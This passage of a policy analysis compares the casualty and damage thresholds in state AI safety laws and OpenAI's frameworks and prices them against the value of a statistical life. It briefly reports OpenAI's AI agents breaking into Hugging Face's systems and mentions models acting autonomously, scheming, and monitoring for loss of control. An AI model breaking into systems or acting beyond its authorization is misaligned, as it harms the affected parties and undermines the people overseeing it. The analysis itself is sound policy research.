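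The people with the best figures on damage may not share them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, explain that when no law required disclosure, most organizations kept cyberattacks quiet for fear of lawsuits and lost reputation, so even insurers lacked good data on what attacks cost. They add that a victim may never learn whether an attacker used AI. The victim would then not know to tell the developer, and the developer might have no reason to investigate.

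A developer risks little by reporting early. All three states let it amend the report later, and New York and Illinois exempt the reports from public records requests. A cautious company would file in the first week and correct the figure afterwards. A less cautious one has only a weak reason to do the same, because the $1 million penalty is less than a tenth of one percent of the damage in this example.

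New York's December text would have avoided most of this difficulty. It required a report within 72 hours of certain smaller events, including a model acting on its own without a user's request, if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A $400 million attack by a model acting on its own would very likely have qualified in the first week, whatever the final damage. The amended act has California's narrower list of reportable incidents, so if an attack hurts nobody, a developer would usually have to report it only if the damage passed $1 billion.

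A casualty count can change too. Three days after a nerve agent attack, hospitals might report 20 dead and 28 seriously injured, a total of 48. If six of the injured die the following week, the total stays at 48 because the acts count deaths and serious injuries together. It passes 50 only if doctors find more victims or reclassify injuries as serious. Each change concerns a particular person with a medical record or death certificate, so an official who doubts the total can review each case. Deaths from a cyberattack are harder to count. A patient who dies after a hospital's computers fail, for instance, might have died anyway. Investigators can still examine each death, whereas a damage estimate for 300 companies depends partly on what those companies choose to include.

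The acts also treat imminent physical harm as more urgent than imminent property damage. The 24-hour deadline for emergencies covers only an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, so an attack that is about to destroy another $600 million of property does not trigger it unless it also poses such a risk.

### When crossing the threshold limits liability

Another Illinois bill used a paired threshold to protect developers. SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damages to rights in property, caused through a CBRN weapon or a model's unsupervised criminal conduct. A developer would not be liable for such harm unless it acted intentionally or recklessly. To qualify for this protection, it would normally need to have published a safety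 protocol and a transparency report, and to have followed the protocol. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) reported that the bill was in a Senate committee, with a deadline of April 24, 2026.

Under this bill, a lower threshold helps the developer. If the chemical attack killed 60 people and seriously injured few others, the victims' families could sue the developer for negligence under ordinary law, because the threshold is 100. They would have lost that claim if the sponsors had cut the number to 50, as California and New York did. Oddly, a merely careless developer could be liable for 99 deaths and serious injuries but not for 100.

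A developer also benefits from a low damage estimate under the reporting laws, because it has nothing to report below $1 billion, but would benefit from a high one under SB 3444. In the cyberattack above, a company that lost $4 million could sue for negligence while total damage was $400 million. By trial, the developer could argue that the total had reached $1.3 billion and that the claim was therefore barred. The victim would then have to argue that the other 299 companies had exaggerated their losses.

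*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI said the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities doesn't usually depend on a company's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove where AI was involved. Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected that developers would get near-total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project, quoted in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), said the bill had a slim chance of passing and cited a poll in which 90 percent of Illinois respondents opposed exempting AI companies from liability.

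The best argument for a shield would be that liability does little to prevent catastrophes. Schwarcz and Wolff come close to saying this. They doubt that insurers can price catastrophic AI risks or push developers toward better safeguards, and they think California was wise to concentrate on reporting instead. But they argue against relying on additional liability, which gives little reason to remove existing liability. Their argument also doesn't cover compensation, which victims would need even if the threat of a lawsuit had not made the developer more careful.

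## OpenAI and other developers: thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars

OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets a much higher threshold than the three states' laws. The company uses this policy to decide which of its models' abilities need special safeguards. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. If "thousands" starts at 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is 40 times California's for people and 200 times for money. The chemical attack with 60 deaths and the cyberattack that destroys $1.2 billion of property both fall far below it.

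The gap between the two dollar thresholds can be smaller than it looks, because OpenAI counts all economic damage while California counts only property damage. In the halted factory from the opening section, property damage was one twenty-fifth of the economic loss. In the same proportion, a $200 billion outage would include $8 billion of property damage, eight times California's limit. For an attack that mainly destroys property, OpenAI's threshold is still close to 200 times California's.

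### The definition since 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined "catastrophic risk" as any risk that could result in hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or in the severe harm or death of "many individuals". Only the economic damage had a number, so nobody could have calculated an implied exchange rate between dollars and casualties. The April 2025 version kept the dollar figure and replaced "many individuals" with thousands of people. An attack that killed 300 people could arguably have qualified under the 2023 wording, but it doesn't qualify now. In the footnote containing the new definition, OpenAI explains that it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, but it doesn't explain why it chose these particular figures.

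OpenAI has since promised another revision. In July 2026 its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 18 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates back to 2023. The dollar figure, at least, does date from then. The April 2025 text still appears to be current. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that on November 5, 2026, OpenAI rated a new model "Critical", the higher of the two levels in that text.

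### Two thresholds in one company

OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on May 28 to explain how it meets California's law and the European Union's code of practice for AI. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or loss in a single incident. OpenAI acknowledges that its older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, and explains that the older policy also serves to advance the science of managing severe risks.

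| | Preparedness Framework, 2023 | Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Severe harm to or death of "many individuals" | Death or grave injury of thousands | More than 50 fatalities |
| Money | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | The same | $1 billion of property damage or loss |
| Limited to a single incident | No | No | Yes |
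| Persuasion and manipulation | Tracked | Outside the framework | Covered, but the approach is exploratory |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Under research | Covered, with threat models still under research |

The governance framework's figure of 50 fatalities leaves out serious injuries, which California counts together with deaths. A nerve agent that killed ten people and seriously injured 200 would meet California's limit four times over but fall short of the framework's figure. An attack that gravely injured 3,000 people and killed none would even count as severe harm under OpenAI's much higher threshold without meeting the literal wording of its lower one. The omission probably has no legal effect, because the company also commits in the same document to managing catastrophic risks as California defines them. But an employee who relied on the number alone would wrongly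 conclude that these events fall below California's limit.

The two thresholds affect different decisions. The 2025 definition helps determine which abilities OpenAI tracks, and so when it has to add safeguards or stop developing a model. These commitments are voluntary. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The threshold of 50 people or $1 billion has legal consequences. OpenAI has designated the governance framework as the document California's law requires it to publish, so the state can seek a penalty if the company doesn't follow it. Breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework would probably not violate the act. If one of OpenAI's models materially contributed to the chemical attack with 60 deaths, the company would have to report the attack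 to California, even though its own policy would not class the deaths as severe harm.

OpenAI's higher threshold can also cover losses that California's lower one misses. Suppose criminals use a model to carry out 100,000 separate cyberattacks in a year, each costing the victim $2 million. The losses total $200 billion, but each attack falls far below $1 billion. California's definition would not apply unless a court treated the attacks as one incident. OpenAI's 2025 definition does not require a single incident, and elsewhere in the policy the company worries about models that increase the volume of existing cyberattacks. That concern fits the definition best if many small losses can be added together, but OpenAI does not say whether they can.

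### From severe harm to a capability level

OpenAI identifies an ability that could lead to the harm and tests for that ability, because no test can directly measure whether a model will kill 2,000 people.

OpenAI tracks a category of ability only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route from the ability to severe harm, a way to measure the ability, and potential harm above the threshold. The danger must also be new, meaning that nobody could cause the same harm at the same scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. Finally, the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. The three tracked categories are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research).

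For each category, OpenAI then describes what a model would have to be able to do to reach the "High" or "Critical" level. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that "High" ability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" ability could open new ones.

| Level | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Have sufficient safeguards before release |
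| Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention | Finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks on them without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Have sufficient safeguards during development too, and halt development until it has specified them |

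For biology, OpenAI tests whether a model can supply sensitive information at five stages of making a weapon, from the initial idea to the release, including how to fix problems in the laboratory. Staff compare the scores from automated tests with performance levels they chose in advance. The Safety Advisory Group can ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to misuse the model, before it judges whether the model has reached a capability level.

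OpenAI applied this method to its model Astra in the summer of 2026. In August it announced that results from preliminary tests were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. By September 1, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that Astra met that level, because with the right tools it could find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems. Two days later the company released the model with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions (*Safety overview*, 2026). The criterion at each point was what the model could do to software, so no one had to estimate whether an attack would cost $2 billion or $200 billion.

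Deriving a capability level from a number of deaths would require several further estimates. Suppose 20 groups a year try to make a nerve agent, and a model raises each group's chance of success from 1 percent to 6 percent. On average, that adds one attack a year. If each attack kills 60 people, the additional deaths take more than 33 years to reach 2,000, but if each kills 3,000, the first attack is enough. The time needed to reach 2,000 deaths depends on how many groups try, how much the model helps them and how many people each attack kills. A test of laboratory troubleshooting helps estimate only how much the model helps. In its governance framework, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it gives no figures.

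### What the numbers decide

The governance framework gives good reason to doubt that OpenAI's High and Critical levels depend on the severity figures at all. It sorts abilities into three tiers, and for both biology and cybersecurity, tiers 2 and 3 repeat those levels almost word for word. If OpenAI had derived the levels from a threshold of thousands of deaths, a threshold of 50 deaths should have produced lower ones. It does add a tier 1, for models that offer little more than public sources or help with known methods of attack, but it doesn't attach specific safeguards to any tier.

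OpenAI has also changed its criteria for the High and Critical levels while keeping the dollar figure the same. In 2023 it rated a model Critical if the model would enable anyone to create a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. The 2025 text would rate the same help High for biological and chemical threats. The 2023 version also defined Critical cyber ability in terms of "all software projects", which OpenAI later changed to many well-defended critical systems.

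The severity threshold should matter more when OpenAI chooses its categories, but even there its effect is hard to isolate. The company stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, saying the risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion. It had tracked persuasion in 2023 with the same dollar figure in place, so that figure can't explain the change. The reason might be the new figure of thousands of people, or the new requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a research list largely because much of the relevant information is classified and the company can't fully study the danger, not because the potential harm was too small. It does track self-improvement, although it describes the danger mainly as AI progress too fast for the company to oversee, and deaths or financial losses would come only later.

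A severity figure could matter most in practice when OpenAI judges whether its safeguards are good enough. One argument it accepts for releasing a dangerous model is that its monitoring will stop malicious users before they reach "an unacceptable scale of harm". Suppose the monitoring would catch attackers after a first attack that kills 60 people, but before they can make enough nerve agent to kill thousands. That might be sufficient if severe harm starts at 2,000 deaths, but it would not be if severe harm starts at 50.

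However, OpenAI sets no numerical probability and requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 text, objects that the requirements for High models leave it very unclear how much assurance would be enough. A precise definition of severe harm does little to constrain the company if it can decide for itself how much risk of that harm is acceptable.

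OpenAI's latest proposal for the industry would move further away from deaths and dollars. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, the company suggests that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond successive levels of general capability. It favors measuring these levels partly by perplexity, a statistic for how well a model predicts text. A perplexity limit would not distinguish a model's skill in biology from its skill in hacking, and on its own it would not show how much harm either could do.

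### Other developers

Companies have borrowed parts of their safety policies from one another. OpenAI says that Meta's policy helped inform its five criteria for tracking an ability, and that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Companies that share procedures can still define severe harm differently. The definition that outside reviewers constructed for Google DeepMind's safety case starts at just over 100 deaths, which is much closer to California's threshold than to OpenAI's.

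The choice of threshold affects how much a developer has to prove. It is easier to argue that a model could not cause thousands of deaths by scheming than that it could not cause 101. If Google DeepMind had adopted OpenAI's definition, its safety case would have had to rule out far fewer events. A policy that describes severe harm only in words leaves readers to decide how many deaths count, as the phrase "mass casualties" did in SB 1047. Words can cover harms that have no natural count, such as the loss of fair elections, but an outsider then can't easily show that the company has chosen the wrong threshold.

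California's law makes these differences matter less, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI must all explain how they manage risks above its threshold, whatever definition each prefers.

### Arguments for and against a high threshold

The time and computing power that safeguards require support OpenAI's argument about attention. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. A company could not take such measures for every ability that might contribute to 50 deaths. Giving medical advice to millions of people might contribute to that many if the model makes occasional mistakes. A duty to halt development, in particular, needs a threshold high enough that ordinary products don't cross it.

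A high threshold also excludes fewer small disasters than it appears to, because safeguards against large attacks can also prevent smaller ones. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent gives no help to attackers, whether they hope to kill 60 people or 6,000. OpenAI describes the danger at the High level as more frequent attacks with known agents, and many such attacks would kill far fewer than thousands of people. OpenAI also says that its other safety measures deal with many harms below the threshold.

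The objection is more convincing for categories that the company leaves out. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that many problems of persuasion need a response from society but denies that this excuses OpenAI from tracking them. The post cites the company's 2023 description of Critical persuasion, a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Such a model could decide an election without killing anyone or damaging property. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead restrict political uses in its terms of service and watch for violations after release. The governance framework does cover manipulation, but there too OpenAI prefers monitoring after release to testing before it.

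Smaller incidents can also reveal weaknesses that would matter in a larger one. The break-in at Hugging Face affected one company's systems and presumably cost nowhere near hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI still slowed its work because of the break-in and the early evidence about Astra. The definition of severe harm allowed this response but did not require it.

A focus on the worst outcomes can leave a gap even within a tracked category, as chemical weapons show. Because biological attacks can be more severe than chemical ones, OpenAI prioritizes tests of biological ability and uses the results to rate models for biology and chemistry together. This shortcut is harmless when abilities in the two fields rise together, as they may usually do. But a model that was unusually good at chemistry and mediocre at biology could help a group make a nerve agent and still receive a rating below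 High.

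## The value of a statistical life as a test of the numbers

The three state laws imply an exchange rate of $20 million a person, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework implies roughly $100 million. Neither California's legislators nor OpenAI explained how they chose their figures, so judging the rates requires an outside standard. US agencies use one, the value of a statistical life (VSL), to decide whether a safety rule prevents enough deaths to justify its cost. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date, puts the VSL at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $13.7 million for 2024.

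### From a small payment to a price per death

Suppose each of 100,000 people faces a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying from some hazard this year, so that one death is expected among them. If each person would pay $142 to remove the risk, the group would pay $14.2 million to prevent that expected death. This total is the value of a statistical life (VSL). It also equals one person's payment divided by the size of the risk, or $142 ÷ (1/100,000).

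The VSL measures how people trade income against small changes in their risk of death, as they do when they pay extra for a safer car. In this example, nobody knows who would have died, and the $14.2 million is not a price anyone has agreed to die for. *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks* (Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues, 2010) attributes some of the controversy over such figures to the misleading phrase "value of life".

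Federal agencies rely mostly on estimates from wages. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one pays $1,420 more a year and carries an extra 1-in-10,000 annual risk of death. Across 10,000 workers, that adds up to $14.2 million more in wages and, on average, one more death each year. Real jobs differ in other ways too, so economists use statistical methods to separate the effect of fatal risk on pay from those of education, nonfatal injuries and other factors. In the study that Robinson and colleagues prefer, the economist W. Kip Viscusi compared 1997 wages with records of deaths at work from 1992 to 1997. He estimated a VSL of $4.7 million in 1997 prices, with a 95 percent confidence interval of $3.7 million to $5.9 million. These studies leave out children and retired people, and they work best if workers know roughly how dangerous their jobs are.

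Researchers can survey anyone about any hazard, for example by asking what people would pay for a treatment that reduces their risk of a certain illness. The payments are hypothetical, though, and Robinson and colleagues found that respondents in many surveys hardly changed their offers when the size of the risk changed. If someone offers $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk and the same amount to remove a risk twice as large, their answers imply a VSL of $14.2 million in the first case and $7.1 million in the second.

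The estimates vary widely even when researchers start from similar evidence. Robinson and colleagues list four reviews that each combined about 25 to 30 American wage studies, and their best estimates range from $2 million to $11.1 million in 2008 prices. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) cites research on other kinds of choices. Soldiers' decisions to re-enlist imply a value of $3 million to $4 million, while a study of airbag rules and used car prices implies $9 million to $11 million.

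The Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal rules, gives agencies a range of acceptable values of a statistical life. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) puts the upper end at roughly $16 million in 2023 prices. The Department of Transportation's $14.2 million is in the upper part of that range, and the states' $20 million is above it.

### The thresholds at $14.2 million a death

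The table below counts every person in a threshold as a death and values each death at $14.2 million. For OpenAI, it again uses 2,000 people and $200 billion.

| Definition | People / money | Implied exchange rate | The people, priced as deaths | The money, as a number of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | 100 / $1 billion | $10 million | $1.42 billion | 70 |
| Current laws in California, New York and Illinois | 50 / $1 billion | $20 million | $710 million | 70 |
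| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | 2,000 / $200 billion | $100 million | $28.4 billion | 14,000 |
| Saeri and colleagues, start of level 4 | 100 / $100 million | $1 million | $1.42 billion | 7 |
| Saeri and colleagues, start of level 5 | 1 million / $100 billion | $100,000 | $14.2 trillion | 7,000 |

To match the VSL, a state would have had to pair its $1 billion limit with a limit of about 70 people. New York's original limit of 100 people implied a value per person 30 percent below the VSL, and its current limit of 50 implies one 41 percent above it. Both values differ from the VSL by a factor of about 1.4, so the change brought the law no closer to it proportionally.

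OpenAI's rate is seven times the VSL. Its wording allows other figures, but even 9,000 people and $200 billion would imply about $22 million a person, still above the VSL. A high rate makes the money limit harder to reach than the limit on people. Deaths that government economists would price at $28.4 billion meet OpenAI's definition, whereas economic damage has to reach $200 billion. On the scale used by Saeri and colleagues, the money limit is the easier one to reach. Level 5 starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which equals only about 7,000 deaths at the Department of Transportation's price.

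The states' $20 million a person also depends on the kind of loss an event causes, because their laws count only property damage. In an outage with the same proportions as the halted factory in the opening section, $1 billion of property damage would come with $25 billion of economic loss. Measured by economic loss, the exchange rate would then be $500 million a person, five times OpenAI's. For an attack that destroys equipment and data but hardly interrupts anyone's work, the rate would stay close to $20 million.

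An analyst with a price per death can also calculate monetized harm, which is the value of deaths and injuries plus material losses. At $14.2 million per death, the 45 deaths in the event that California's rule doesn't cover come to $639 million, and the $900 million of property damage brings the total to about $1.54 billion. An attack that kills 51 people and damages nothing meets the rule but comes to $724 million, less than half as much. The chemical attack with 60 deaths comes to $852 million, so it is less harmful than the cyberattack that destroyed $1.2 billion of property, although the two were equal at the states' implied rate of $20 million per death.

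The comparison will change as the VSL grows. The Department of Transportation adjusts the VSL for inflation and real incomes, and it rose from $9.1 million in 2012 to $14.2 million in 2025, or about 3.5 percent a year. At that pace, it would reach $20 million around 2035 and equal the states' implied rate if the $1 billion figure stayed the same.

### Serious injuries

The state laws count a serious injury as equal to a death, but federal agencies value an injury at a fraction of the VSL. *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), a guide from the agency that regulates trucks and buses, gives the fraction for each level of the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale, a standard medical ranking. Level 3 on that scale is labeled "serious".

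| Level | Fraction of the VSL | One injury | 50 injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (moderate) | 0.047 | $0.67 million | $33 million |
| 3 (serious) | 0.105 | $1.49 million | $75 million |
| 4 (severe) | 0.266 | $3.78 million | $189 million |
| 5 (critical) | 0.593 | $8.42 million | $421 million |
| Death | 1 | $14.2 million | $710 million |

Fifty level 3 injuries therefore count for about a tenth as much as fifty deaths. These figures cover only the loss of health and quality of life. FMCSA adds medical bills, lost productivity and legal costs separately, so the full cost of an injury is higher. But those added costs would have to exceed $12 million a person for a level 3 injury to count as much as a death.

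The fractions also change the implied exchange rate. Fifty level 3 injuries are equivalent to 5.25 deaths, so $1 billion works out to about $190 million per death. To follow the federal fractions, a drafter could keep the limit of 50 deaths and add a separate limit of about 476 level 3 injuries. Officials would then have to grade every injury, which might take weeks after a large attack. Under the current laws, they only have to decide whether each injury is serious.

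OpenAI's phrase "gravely injured" probably means worse injuries than "seriously injured." Even so, level 5 injuries to 2,000 people would be valued at $16.8 billion, well below the $28.4 billion for 2,000 deaths.

### Whether the ratio is a price

The implied exchange rate is a price on a life only if a threshold's two limits were meant to mark equally severe events. They may instead be independent triggers. A bridge can limit trucks to a weight of 40 tons and a height of 4 meters, but that doesn't make a meter worth ten tons.

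The laws give some support for reading their limits as a price per death. A state imposes the same duties whichever limit an event exceeds, and legislators who thought 51 deaths much worse than $1 billion of damage could have attached heavier duties to the deaths. Wisakanto and colleagues meant the amounts of money in their scale to be equivalent to the deaths, so their usual rate of $10 million per death is an intended price. It is about 30 percent below the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life.

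California, New York and OpenAI each revised the casualty threshold but left the dollar figure unchanged, which suggests that the two are independent triggers. If the drafters had regarded the figures as equivalent, they would have needed to change both or explain that the old figures had not been equivalent, and none of them offered such an explanation.

A state can also have good reasons to set the limits separately. If a model helps a group kill 51 people with a nerve agent, it could help others make one too, and the next attack could be far larger. A state might want a report for that reason, whatever dollar value it puts on 51 lives. Property damage may be a weaker sign of what could follow, because a clumsy program can destroy a lot of data by accident.

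If the triggers are independent, the VSL can't show whether $20 million is too high or too low, but it can still be used to compare the events that the state laws cover with those they don't. The worst event they don't cover combines exactly 50 deaths with exactly $1 billion of property damage, for $1.71 billion of monetized harm. The mildest event they do cover, if "serious" means level 3, is 51 injuries with no deaths or damage, for $76 million. The harm from the first event is more than 20 times greater. Most of that gap arises because the laws count injuries the same as deaths, and the rest because they don't add casualties and property damage together.

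### Large risks and unequal incomes

Economists derive the VSL from small risks, and it doesn't extend to large ones. A person who would pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death would, at the same rate, have to pay $1.42 million to remove a 1-in-10 risk, which is more than most households have. Martin and Pindyck cite a study that used American data on health spending to estimate both the VSL and what a person would pay to escape certain death. It put the VSL at about $8.4 million and the payment at only $447,000, because the payment is limited by how much money people have.

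This limit matters less for the state thresholds than it may seem. Fifty deaths among California's roughly 39 million people amount to a risk of about 1 in 780,000 per person, which is smaller than the risks in many wage studies. Martin and Pindyck argue that the VSL can be used even for a severe pandemic because each person's chance of dying is still small. The VSL fits best when a developer is assessing a model before release and nobody knows who the victims might be. After an attack, the victims are particular people, and the VSL, which prices small risks, does not measure what their families have lost.

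Richer people pay more to reduce risk. Robinson and colleagues use an estimate that the VSL rises by 0.47 percent for each 1 percent rise in income. On that estimate, a population with a quarter of the average American income would have a VSL of about $7.4 million. US agencies adjust the VSL for changes in the whole country's income over time, but not for income differences between groups of Americans, because they would then value poor people's safety less than rich people's.

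A threshold that counts people gives a death in a poor town the same weight as one in a rich town, but the dollar limit can give less weight to harm in poorer places. A cyberattack that destroyed the computers and records of every business in a poor region might cost far less than $1 billion, while one that damaged a few large data centers could cost more and affect fewer people.

### Deaths from terrorism, disasters and accidents

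A single price per death also assumes that people care equally about preventing deaths from different causes. Viscusi tested this in a 2009 study that Robinson and colleagues describe. He asked 1,108 people in the United States to choose between pairs of policies that cost the same but prevented different numbers of deaths. Some questions compared preventing terrorism deaths with preventing traffic deaths, and others compared preventing natural disaster deaths with preventing traffic deaths. By varying the numbers, he could estimate how many traffic deaths people considered as important to prevent as a given number of deaths from terrorism or natural disasters.

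Respondents valued preventing a terrorism death about as much as preventing a traffic death. They valued preventing either one about twice as much as preventing a natural disaster death. Because these results are ratios, converting them to dollars requires a value for one type of death. If a traffic death counts for the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million, a terrorism death would count for about the same and a natural disaster death for about $7.1 million. Fifty deaths would then come to about $710 million in a terrorist attack but about $355 million in an earthquake.

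Vanderbilt Law School's *Study by W. Kip Viscusi looks at values assigned to fatalities* reports his explanation that some respondents seemed to think people in disaster-prone places take more risks when they expect others to cover their losses, while terrorism inspires dread and its potential victims have little control over it. The survey may also have influenced the result, because Viscusi reminded respondents how many people had died on September 11, 2001, before asking them about terrorism. Robinson and colleagues consider it unclear whether a survey based on a wider range of attacks would give the same answer.

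Robinson and colleagues, whose research US Customs and Border Protection partly funded, wanted a value of a statistical life that the Department of Homeland Security could use to assess rules against terrorism. They started with the estimate from Viscusi's wage study, which was $6.5 million after they updated it to 2008 prices and incomes. They then reviewed 15 surveys on how the nature of a risk affects the value of reducing it. In most, people valued reducing the more frightening risk less than twice as highly as reducing the ordinary one. For example, British respondents in one study valued reducing rail risks 50 percent more highly than reducing road risks. Respondents in a Swedish survey valued a reduction in air travel risk twice as highly as an equal reduction in taxi risk.

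A few surveys found much larger differences. British respondents in another study gave deaths in rail accidents 8.7 times the weight of pedestrian deaths, and a Japanese study valued preventing deaths from nuclear power disasters 60 times as highly as preventing deaths from the routine use of fossil fuels. Robinson and colleagues set these two studies aside because the respondents seemed to pay too little attention to how unlikely the disasters were.

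Three of the 15 surveys examined ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probability itself. People would generally pay more to avoid a risk when its probability was unclear, but at most twice as much. The probability of a terrorist attack is highly ambiguous because attacks are rare and attackers adapt to defenses. Robinson and colleagues concluded that the right value for terrorism deaths could be up to twice their base figure, but that the evidence was too weak to say how much higher it should be.

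Doubling today's VSL gives $28.4 million. At that value, 50 deaths come to $1.42 billion, and $1 billion equals about 35 deaths. The states' $20 million per death falls between the ordinary VSL and the doubled one, so it could seem reasonable to someone who thought of their thresholds mainly as a defense against deliberate attacks. OpenAI's $100 million per death is about three and a half times the doubled value.

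*Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* argues against doubling the value for each death. It recommends using the ordinary value and adding an attack's indirect costs, such as economic and psychological effects, case by case. This is the better approach for a severity scale because it reduces the chance of counting fear twice, once in the price of each death and again in the cost of the public's reaction. Robinson and colleagues partly agree, since they think analysts should treat general fear in society separately from the value of preventing deaths.

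The choice can change how hazards rank. At $14.2 million per death, the chemical attack that kills 60 people ranks below the $1.2 billion cyberattack, but at $28.4 million it comes to $1.7 billion and ranks above the cyberattack. The event with 45 deaths and $900 million of damage is the worst of the three at any value between about $6.7 million and $60 million per death, which includes both the ordinary VSL and the doubled one.

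The evidence doesn't show how much extra weight, if any, an AI-assisted attack should receive. None of the 15 surveys covered deaths from a cyberattack or a software failure. Analysts also can't assume that people care equally about all deliberate killings. Newswise summarizes a survey in which respondents consistently put more weight on preventing deaths from mass shootings than from international terrorism, although both involve sudden violence. If that difference holds more widely, even different kinds of attack might need separate prices.

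When government analysts can't estimate the probability of an attack, they can still use these values to calculate how much a rule would have to reduce that probability to pay for itself. The Department of Homeland Security often does this. In its analysis of travel documents at US land borders, as Robinson and colleagues summarize it, the department estimated $2.7 billion for deaths, up to $1.2 billion for injuries and illness, and $1.3 billion for property damage and business disruption, for a total of up to $5.2 billion. A rule that cost $52 million a year would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of such an attack by one percentage point. If the value of the deaths were doubled, the total would be $7.9 billion and a reduction of about 0.66 of a percentage point would be enough. A developer could apply the same method to safeguards that would make a chemical attack less likely.

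### Catastrophes that shrink an economy

Adding deaths to damage at a fixed price per death works for losses that are small compared with a whole economy. Martin and Pindyck study larger losses, from two kinds of catastrophe. One kind, such as a pandemic, kills a fraction of the population but leaves the survivors' consumption (roughly, what they spend on themselves) unchanged. The other reduces everyone's consumption but kills nobody.

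To compare them, Martin and Pindyck ask how far a living person's consumption would have to fall to reduce welfare as much as a death does. The answer depends on two numbers. The first, *s*, is the VSL as a multiple of what a person consumes in a lifetime. Studies put *s* between 3 and 10, and they use 7 for most of their calculations. The other number, *η*, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer. In their model, a death is equivalent to a fall in consumption to a fraction *ε* of its former level, where

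ε = [1 + s(η − 1)]^(1/(1 − η)).

With *s* = 7 and *η* = 2, *ε* is 1/8, so a death counts as much as one person losing 87.5 percent of their consumption. If 5 percent of the population dies, welfare falls as much as if everyone's consumption fell by 26 percent. If 10 percent dies, the equivalent fall is 41 percent.

Each further cut in consumption hurts more than the one before, so twice as many deaths correspond to less than twice the fall in consumption. As a catastrophe grows, a smaller economic loss is enough to match each death. A fixed dollar value per death therefore becomes less accurate at the top of a severity scale.

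But the effect is much too small to explain the low exchange rates there. A million deaths are about 0.3 percent of a population the size of the United States. With the same values of *s* and *η*, the loss of consumption that matches each death would be only about 2 percent lower than for a very small event. Saeri and colleagues' exchange rate falls by 90 percent, from $1 million at the start of level 4 to $100,000 at the start of level 5.

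Martin and Pindyck also find that the value of preventing one catastrophe depends on the risk of others, which a scale that prices one event at a time can't capture. They estimate that society should be willing to give up more than 10 percent of its consumption, permanently, to eliminate the risk of major pandemics. Part of that willingness comes from the separate risk of economic disasters, because a threat of one kind makes people more eager to avoid the other. But society would pay less to eliminate both risks together than the sum of what it would pay to eliminate each alone.

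Martin and Pindyck noted in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, an earlier version of the work, that nuclear terrorism would probably kill people and destroy an economy's buildings and equipment at once. Their 2020 model has deaths and economic losses occurring in separate events, so it doesn't directly price such an attack.

### What US agencies changed in 2025 and 2026

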